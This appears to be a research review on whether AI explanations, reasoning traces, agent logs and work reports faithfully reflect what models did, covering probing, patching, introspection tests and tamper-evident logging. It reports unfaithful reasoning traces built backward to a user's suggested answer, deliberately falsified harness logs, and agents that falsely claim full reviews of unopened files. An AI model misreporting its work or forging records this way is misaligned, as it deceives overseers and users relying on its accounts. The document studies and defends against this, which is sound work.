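Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with a much simpler kind of explanation. They asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and used a second question about the same passage as the changed question. They tested three kinds of explanation: a short justification the model wrote after its answer, a quotation of the sentence that had most influenced the answer, and brief reasoning the model wrote before answering. They identified the most influential sentence by altering the passage and checking how the answer changed. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

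| Model | Justification after the answer | Most influential sentence | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 16.9 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 14.7 | 22.3 |

For Llama, even a sentence picked at random from the passage gave a gain of 4.5 points, more than the model's own justification. However, the prompts that Hong and Roth print do not give the predictor the passage, so a quoted sentence could have helped by revealing what the passage contained rather than how the model works. The quoted sentence's advantage over the justification also depended on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the sentence's gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, compared with 1.6 for the justification.

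The reasoning Llama wrote before answering improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18, so most of what it conveyed was about the passage and the task. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning traces did. Length may account for some of the disagreement. The Qwen 3 traces were over five times as long as the explanations, while Hong and Roth's models wrote only about 30 words of reasoning.

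Both studies chose their changed questions from existing datasets. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from odd behaviour in mostly real conversations and has an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The names had caused the error, although nobody had planted them as a cue.

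Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to write explanations like the agent's. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

### Training models to explain themselves

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the prediction test as a training signal for reasoning traces. A model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and then answers the same question without it. A predictor reads the trace from the first answer and predicts the second. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace until the predictor gets it right, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.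 After this training, a model can still defer to professors, but its trace should mention the professor if and only if the opinion changed the answer.

For gpt-oss-120b, the training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points, on a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Prediction improved by only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The benefit also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. The model had apparently learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to explain itself in general.

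The rewritten traces are also post-rationalizations. The experimenters instruct the model to state in each rewrite that the cue influenced it, and they keep the version that fits the known result. A model trained on such examples might learn to report what drove its answer, or learn which kinds of cue usually sway it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models use private information about themselves to predict their own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, and the models became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8, which made its predictions by reading the same conversations. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had used private information.

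Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how their internal activity affects their output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. After training on a few tens of thousands of examples, the models had some success on new cases. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one. Some of these questions concern internal activity that an outsider can't see in a conversation, which may be why self-knowledge helped more here. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods, so a model could also learn those methods' mistakes.

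### What prediction cannot show

Suppose a clerk has watched a bank's model refuse a thousand applicants and has worked out that it tends to refuse people from certain postcodes. The clerk could write "refused because of the postcode" under every refusal from those areas, and anyone who read these explanations could predict the model's decisions well. Then the model refuses an applicant from one of those areas because a typing error gives their age as seven, and the clerk writes the same explanation. It is wrong about this decision, but it would still do well on most changed questions because it helps predict what will happen to the applicant's neighbours.

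A model with a good general theory of its own behaviour could do the same. Comparing its explanations with an outsider's doesn't rule this out, since the model may just have a better theory. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* makes the same point about people, whose accurate reports can come from watching themselves or from common beliefs about how minds work.

Poor prediction is also ambiguous. Qwen 3 32B sometimes answers the same question differently on different runs, so even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. Good prediction on average is weak evidence about cases where a model has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport and leave open whether their results would hold for a model that had one.

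A direct test of whether a model's explanation depends on how it reached its answer would have to vary the method while keeping the answer the same, which requires knowing which method the model used. For simple addition, researchers have traced the method inside a model and found that the model's explanation described a different one.

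## Measurements inside the model

Finding out which method a model used requires looking at the numbers it computes along the way. For each word or word fragment in the text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers reads and updates. The model turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next word, and those scores into probabilities.

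Researchers study activations mainly with three techniques. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the activations. The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from a middle layer, which shows the words the model would give the highest probability if it stopped there. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes.

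Patching is the only one of these methods that intervenes on the model. Suppose a bank's model reads a loan application that includes a postcode. A probe could probably recover the postcode from the activations, because the model has just read it, but this wouldn't show that the postcode affected the decision. To test that, a researcher would have to change the activations that carry the postcode and see whether a refusal becomes an approval. A suitable control is an equally large change in a random direction.

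Failing to find a signal is also weak evidence that it is absent. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that partway through a model's trace, simple probes predicted its final answer little better than guessing, while probes that combined activations from many words succeeded. The logit lens also assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), this makes its readings of earlier layers uninterpretable.

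### What makes a model add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss use patching to find out what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attach a citation. They give the model a short document and a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and instruct it to cite the document only for information that came from it. In one run, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and in the other, it is an unrelated sentence of the same form.

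After the answer, the model either opens a bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. Its preference is the bracket's score minus the full stop's. Van Dort and Heuss copy activations between the two runs and calculate how much of the difference in preference each one accounts for:

```
            preference after patching  −  preference with unrelated document
score  =  --------------------------------------------------------------------
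          preference with relevant document  −  preference with unrelated document
```

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −6 with the unrelated one and −1 after patching. The score is then 5/10, so the patch restored half of the difference. (These figures are fictional.)

Both runs use the same question, but copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or remove the model's preference for a citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these activations mark the name as one that also appears in the document. Many components in the middle layers then have to work together. Disrupting a single one could remove over 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single one typically recovered only 10–30%.

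If a model cites what it used, its citation should depend heavily on the activations at the answer word, "Kampala". Those activations were not among the strongest influences, so van Dort and Heuss suspect that the model decides whether to cite by matching names, separately from finding the answer. This would fit the planting test, in which a few copied words could draw a citation to the wrong passage. But the evidence is less clear because signals from earlier layers come together at the answer word just before the model chooses between the bracket and the full stop. The unrelated document also lacked both the name and the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

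Van Dort and Heuss also tried to repair bad citations. Multiplying the output of one group of components by 1.2 restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Multiplying the output of another group by 0.6 removed nine of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. Across the whole set of questions, though, strengthening the components produced more right and wrong citations. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, not whether it used the document. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening them raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

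These results come from one small model, tested mostly on short questions with a single document. The patching covered only questions that shared one template and produced a clear preference in each run. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model finds the answer, so they could not compare that with how it produces the citation. An overseer cannot yet use their method to determine whether a particular citation is faithful.

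### Answers that form before the trace

Researchers studying reasoning traces have mostly asked when the answer becomes readable in the activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions of four kinds, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They applied a probe to the activations just before each trace began. Given one question that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it went on to answer "no", the probe correctly distinguished them at least 98% of the time for anachronisms and for questions about acceptable behaviour. The figure was 69–88% for puzzles about the order of objects, where writing a trace raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

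A high probe score doesn't by itself show that the model decided early. In one test sentence, a soldier uses an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a probe might detect that anachronism before the model has decided on an answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, rather than a stored answer. They therefore tested whether the signal affects the answer by steering the model, which means pushing its activations toward the opposite answer while it writes.

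For every model and task, steering changed answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being steered toward. In others, the trace stated the facts correctly but the model drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues take these as signs that the answer came from somewhere other than the trace. But they also steered the model as it gave its answer, which could have changed the answer directly. To check their automatic judge, they reclassified 200 of the altered traces. The judge had originally marked 108 of these as both false and illogical, which looks more like damaged reasoning than a decision made in advance.

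A model's early answer can still change. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, so the models seldom needed their traces. But a misleading trace changed over half of every model's answers about anachronisms.

Steering worked poorly on gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study that its developers had trained to reason at length. The probe still predicted the model's answers about anachronisms well, but steering along the same direction changed hardly any more of them than steering in a random direction. The model may not use the signal that the probe reads, because it works out its answer in the trace. Or this kind of steering may be too crude for such a model.

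Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they had both a probe and a monitor predict the final answer. The monitor was another language model that read the text so far and could decline to guess. On general exam questions, the probe was accurate long before the monitor. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. In one trace, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed the same.

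On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable gradually, at about the same rate in the activations as in the text. The difference between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the exam questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference fell from 0.435 on the exam questions to 0.227 on the harder science questions, so about half the gap remained.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its reasoning trace, across nine models and seven benchmarks. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits at step 3 and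 the answer appears at step 10. The two measures agree at steps 1, 2 and 10, so agreement is 30%. Average agreement across models and benchmarks was 61.9%.

Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, in which the trace continues but the probability of the answer hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after its answer is settled.

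Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. A model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and a trace that merely lists the right answer among the options counts as having reached it. On one set of exam questions, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. There is no obvious reason why the 14-billion version would reason so differently, and a difference in how it words its answers could also produce the low agreement.

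### Whether the later steps check the answer

After settling on an answer, a model might continue reasoning to check it. Li and colleagues tested whether these later steps matter by replacing one, in 1,733 cases, with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance variation. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random other step lowered it by 2.1. The later steps therefore mattered less, although replacing any single step made little difference.

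They also cut traces short and made the model answer. The table compares accuracy after a cut at one of the later steps with accuracy after a cut two steps away.

| Task | Cases | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 39 | +10.3 |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| Exam questions | 400 | +4.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 363 | −0.3 |
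| Graduate-level science | 161 | −0.6 |
| Symbolic logic | 400 | −4.5 |

Stopping at the later step was better on the first four tasks, the opposite of what one would expect if the model needed to continue. The last three differences could be due to chance. But on symbolic logic, replacing a later step with unrelated text lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so at least some of the text after apparent commitment improved accuracy on that task.

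Neither test rules out that the model is checking its answer. If someone adds up a bill correctly and then adds it up again, the second sum doesn't change the total, and neither would removing it. A check changes the result only when the first answer was wrong. Li and colleagues also report that the model's answer never changed during a confabulated step in the 314 cases they examined. But they defined these steps by how little the probability of the answer changed, so a check that overturned an answer would probably have been classified differently.

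Such checks do occur. DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the versions differ, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. A probe's confidence is therefore a forecast of an answer that can still change. Phrases that express reconsideration are also some evidence of a change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and similar turns in 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces and 2.0% in traces where the probe was confident throughout. The difference is real, but it doesn't support their abstract's statement that such turns appear "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot.

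When a model settles on an answer also reveals little about its reasons. It can settle early because of the considerations it later writes down, or late because of one it leaves out. The trace may still mislead an overseer by presenting a question as open when the model has nearly settled it.

All of these measurements require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can usually make them only on models whose developers publish the parameters. The nine models that Li and colleagues tested have at most 32 billion parameters each. The same percentages may not apply to the leading commercial models.

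### An addition that the model describes wrongly

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum had to end in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

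Every step in that explanation is correct, and it leads to the right answer, but it describes the method schools teach, not the one the model used. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately developed its own method of adding because that method produced correct sums. Training didn't require the explanation to match the method.

*Circuit Tracing* explains that the tracing may miss or distort some of the computation because it uses a "replacement model", in which simpler components stand in for parts of the original. Evidence from three other models also points away from schoolbook carrying. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that these models represent numbers along a spiral and proposes that they add by rotating it. But nobody made Claude 3.5 Haiku carry digits and then asked it again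 how it added, which would show directly whether its explanation depends on its method.

Using the same technique, the researchers also found a trace that the model had built backward. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out an answer of 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. It divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and multiplied by 5 to reach the user's answer. Suppressing the activations that represented the suggested 4 moved its cosine value away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace ended with those instead.

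### Whether models can detect their own internal states

Models are sometimes right about what is happening inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for reports that meet several conditions. One condition, grounding, requires the internal state and the model's description of it to be causally coupled. Another requires that the model not simply infer the state from what it has already written.

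Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the activations in a new conversation. When told that researchers might inject thoughts, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They also added details that nobody could verify, such as how intense it felt.

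*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In this experiment, a model's report of an injected concept is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is not good evidence that there was none. If half of all conversations contained an injection, and a model detected 20% of the injections and never raised a false alarm, 44% of its denials would be wrong.

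Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to explaining a decision. The experimenters inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it, and the model called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its explanation thus depended on its earlier internal state, but it was wrong, since the experimenters had chosen the word both times.

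Later work has questioned what such reports show. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this bias fully explained its apparent detections. Trials without an injection can't reveal the bias, because the injection causes it. However, the bias can't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, and it may be specific to small models.

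In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or at none, and asked the model to say which, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Three open models found the right word 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result. The experimenters had selected the concepts that worked best, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general. One model also falsely reported an injection in 37% of the trials without one.

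Zou and colleagues used activation patching to find one small group of components that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position it reports. When they redirected the second group to a different word, the model often reported a different position. This is unusually direct evidence that a self-report depends on identifiable internal activity.

Detecting a concept injected into a model's activations is still far from explaining a decision. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input, so they may only be noticing that something is unusual. Training helps with detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, without false alarms. But *Did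 I See It or Think It?* (2026) points to evidence that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state being reported.

Earlier work found that a model learns to explain its own internals better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from how the models are built. A model already represents information in its own format, while another model would have to learn to translate it. If so, the advantage is real but doesn't show that the model examines itself.

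A model may not report an internal state even when that state affects its behaviour. Anthropic's study of verbalizable representations concludes that models can put only a small part of their internal processing into words. This might explain why a model can sometimes name an injected concept but not describe how it adds numbers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave models an internal state representing pain, which changed their behaviour and remained readable where they formed their answers. After training, the models could name the state without error. Without that training, asking them about it produced at most 2.2 percentage points more reports than the control conditions did.

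## Agent logs compared with an independent record

Few overseers can see a model's activations, but an agent's actions pass through ordinary software that people can monitor. The harness runs each tool call, sends the result back to the model, and saves messages and results to the log as it goes.

An agent log contains only what the harness is programmed to save. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the refusal. The remaining entries are all true, but nothing in the log indicates that anything is missing.

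### Hash chains and signatures

The usual way to protect a log is the hash chain mentioned earlier. A hash function computes each fingerprint from an entry and the fingerprint before it, and changing one character of the entry produces a different result:

```
fingerprint 1  =  hash( starting value + entry 1 )
fingerprint 2  =  hash( fingerprint 1  + entry 2 )
fingerprint 3  =  hash( fingerprint 2  + entry 3 )
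```

If someone later changes entry 1, all three fingerprints should change, so an auditor who recomputes them will find that they no longer match the stored ones.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter it and recompute the chain, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes a fingerprint for every batch of entries on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 entries. In the paper's tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Signatures are also limited, because whoever holds the signing key can still sign a consistent false history (Arslan, 2026, *Janus*).

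None of this ensures that the entries are true. Zhao and colleagues proved that it also can't show that a self-written log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal.

Logs can also lose entries without anyone tampering with them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed that it had saved an entry before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashing the database erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries doesn't break the links between the remaining ones.

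Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half of the runs, aider left out the model's reply. In the other half, it added a fabricated sentence in which the model reported that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Gaps in ordinary logs

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software only adds to, and one of these included a checksum that the software computes itself. The other thirteen kept no such log.

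A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from a second company also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked only a sample of the audit's other findings and agreed with 26 of the 33. The audit leaves out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code, so it doesn't show what records their developers keep.

The researchers ran SWE-agent unmodified and compared its logs with their own record. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the log lacked at least one tool call in 19 of 28 runs. The model made 412 calls in total, and the logs omitted 37. Of the 37 missing calls, the model had sent 21 alongside other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

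SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they probably changed nothing in the files, but an investigator would get an incomplete account of what the model had tried to do. The problem also varies by model. By a stricter count of logs that would mislead a reader, SWE-agent produced 4 in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. A log that is reliable with one model can therefore become unreliable when a developer switches to another. Across all five harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

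### What readers can tell from a log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would still notice that something was wrong. They had the five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks, some modelled on real production failures. They then gave each log to three language models, along with the output of the failing test and the final code changes.

The models usually named the fault the agent had been working on. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. None exceeded 17% when given only the finished code. The log accounts for only part of this difference, because Claude named the fault in 64% of runs from the test output and code changes alone.

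The readers were much worse at noticing false entries. The researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, by removing, changing or adding an entry. They showed readers the original and the altered copy in separate sessions and asked whether anyone had altered the log. Three people also judged each copy, and the table uses their majority verdict. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming one log in ten is altered.

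| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Share of warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini caught the most alterations because it raised warnings indiscriminately. Claude did best overall, but it missed half of the alterations, and about half of its warnings would be false.

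These figures apply to careful forgeries. The researchers refined their alterations over five rounds, until Claude could no longer reliably tell which of two side-by-side copies had been altered. In the first round it chose correctly 84% of the time, so clumsier changes would be easier to spot.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether each aider log was a faithful account, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Both models did better with the invented sentence about passing tests, which Claude flagged all 14 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, so a reader who isn't looking for a forgery may repeat it.

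The models also overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label the ones that did. Claude labeled 87% of its passages this way, but a mechanical check found that 69% qualified. Gemini labeled 96%, and the check found 41%. Even the check's figures are on the high side, because they count tool results that the harness itself had filed.

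### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to communicate with the model and act on files and programs, so they put recording software at both points, outside the harness's control:

```
model  <--- messages --->  harness  <--- commands --->  files and programs
               |              |               |
               v              v               v
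            ledger      harness's log      ledger
```

The software keeps a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log, so no one has to judge which entries look suspicious. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out, and if it appears only in the log, someone invented or changed it.

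The test with 84 runs of GPT-5.5 on three harnesses was the fairest because every rule was fixed before the runs began. The table also includes two harnesses tested later under the same rules. Its last column counts false alarms from the check for invented or changed messages.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider with a falsified log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115 |
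| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A check too lenient to flag anything would also raise no false alarms. As a control, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all of them.

There are two figures for DeepSeek because a harness logs some text that it never sends to the model. The ledger has no copy of this text, so the rules need exemptions for it. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the check flagged 37 honest logs. After they read the logs and wrote more exemptions, it flagged one. The second figure is therefore not a fair estimate of how the check would do on unfamiliar logs, which is why the GPT-5.5 runs matter.

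Most of the 37 false alarms came from the last tool result of a run, which the harness saves but does not need to send back to the model. Exempting that result from the checks stops those false alarms but also hides real changes to it. In one of the two alterations that the checks missed on the 84 runs, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final test output.

The check for omissions has a different weakness. It flagged six honest logs from a harness called cline because cline had shortened some long files when saving them. The logs did differ from the ledger, but an auditor would have to work out that the differences were harmless.

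### A lie told to the model as well

A ledger of messages can't expose a false result that the harness sends to both the model and the log. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to replace a failing test's output with passing output before it reached the model or the log. The harness's next message to the model contained the false result, so the ledger recorded it and matched the log.

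The other half of the ledger revealed the deception, because the recording software had saved the exit code that the test really returned. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. The deception took effect in 11 runs, and the exit codes revealed it in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. An exit code shows only whether a program reported success, not what it printed, so a harness could still falsify the contents of a file, for example, without changing any exit code.

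### Costs and limits of the ledger

In principle, the ledger needs to store only 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the software kept each version. Recording a call to the model added about a millisecond. The researchers also had a model try to write false entries that would escape the checks, and they fixed the weakness it found.

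The ledger is not independent if the company that operates the agent also controls it, because the company could then falsify both the ledger and the agent's logs. The model provider's records offer some protection. The provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly, but for the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

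The tests also used tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox where the harness could reach the model only through the recording software. An agent with a web browser and access to someone's email has many more ways to act. Zhao and colleagues note that even a log that matches an independent record can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, puts independent recorders at five points, including messages between agents and changes to an agent's memory. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. But the design has the same limit, because it can't number what passes through an unmonitored channel.

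*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the recipient of an agent's action issue a receipt for it. The recipient is independent of the agent, but an auditor still has to obtain all the receipts. If twenty exist and the operator of the receipt log returns only ten, those ten will still pass every cryptographic check. The proposed remedies are to download the whole log or to store the receipts in several independent logs.

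### Recording an action before it happens

Comparing an agent's log with an independent record reveals omissions after they happen. Some designs try to prevent them by requiring a log entry for an action to take effect. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a log is complete only if no action can take effect without an entry. Instructing the agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug could make it act without logging.

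Shaw's service normally works this way. It sends a decision only after the database has safely stored it. If storage fails, it returns an error, and the agent's software can then refuse to make the tool call. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision a client received was in the log. But storing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second on the laptop Shaw used.

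The log can now contain too many entries rather than too few. The service recorded 287 decisions that clients never received and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An entry therefore shows that the service allowed a tool call, but the call may not have run.

Arslan's system, Janus, applies the same principle to agents that make payments and holds each payment until the decision that permits it is in a signed log. While preparing an experiment, Arslan found that Janus could count a person's approval of a payment of 100 toward a different payment of 1,000,000. Janus had already passed its own audit, which checked each decision separately and so could not detect that the approval belonged to another payment.

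### Work reports compared with what the agent did

Most users never open a log and rely on the agent's work report instead. The harness writes the log, not the model, so researchers can use it to check the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) did this for twelve models on five reviewing tasks. One task was to check 240 mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service of 221 files was ready for release. The agent was instructed to report how it had scoped its review, and all the files fitted within each proprietary model's context window.

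The researchers ran each task 20 times per model, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks. They counted a file as opened if a tool result contained at least one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from these incomplete runs with the list of files opened. The table gives the results for some of the models.

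| Model | Runs that missed a file | Report disclosed the gap | Report left it out | Report falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

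The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Overall, 80.4% of the reports from these runs were misleading, either because they claimed a full review or because they left out the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but left out that it had never opened 85 of them. In an honest report, Claude Opus 5 explained that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the main group it had not read.

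The reports also matched the work poorly. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Such a claim is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent read.

Runs with a false claim of a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Runs that disclosed a gap missed 77%. Disclosure doesn't make a review better, but it lets the user know that someone still has to check the rest.

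Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment with six of the models in which they either required or prohibited subagents, other agents that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews to 195 out of 600, from 342 out of 600 when they were prohibited. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%, which Smyth and colleagues take as evidence that subagents do not improve honesty. But because fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs that misled the user fell from 46% to about 30%.

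Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look successful, but they did not test this. They say OpenAI has tried to correct this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

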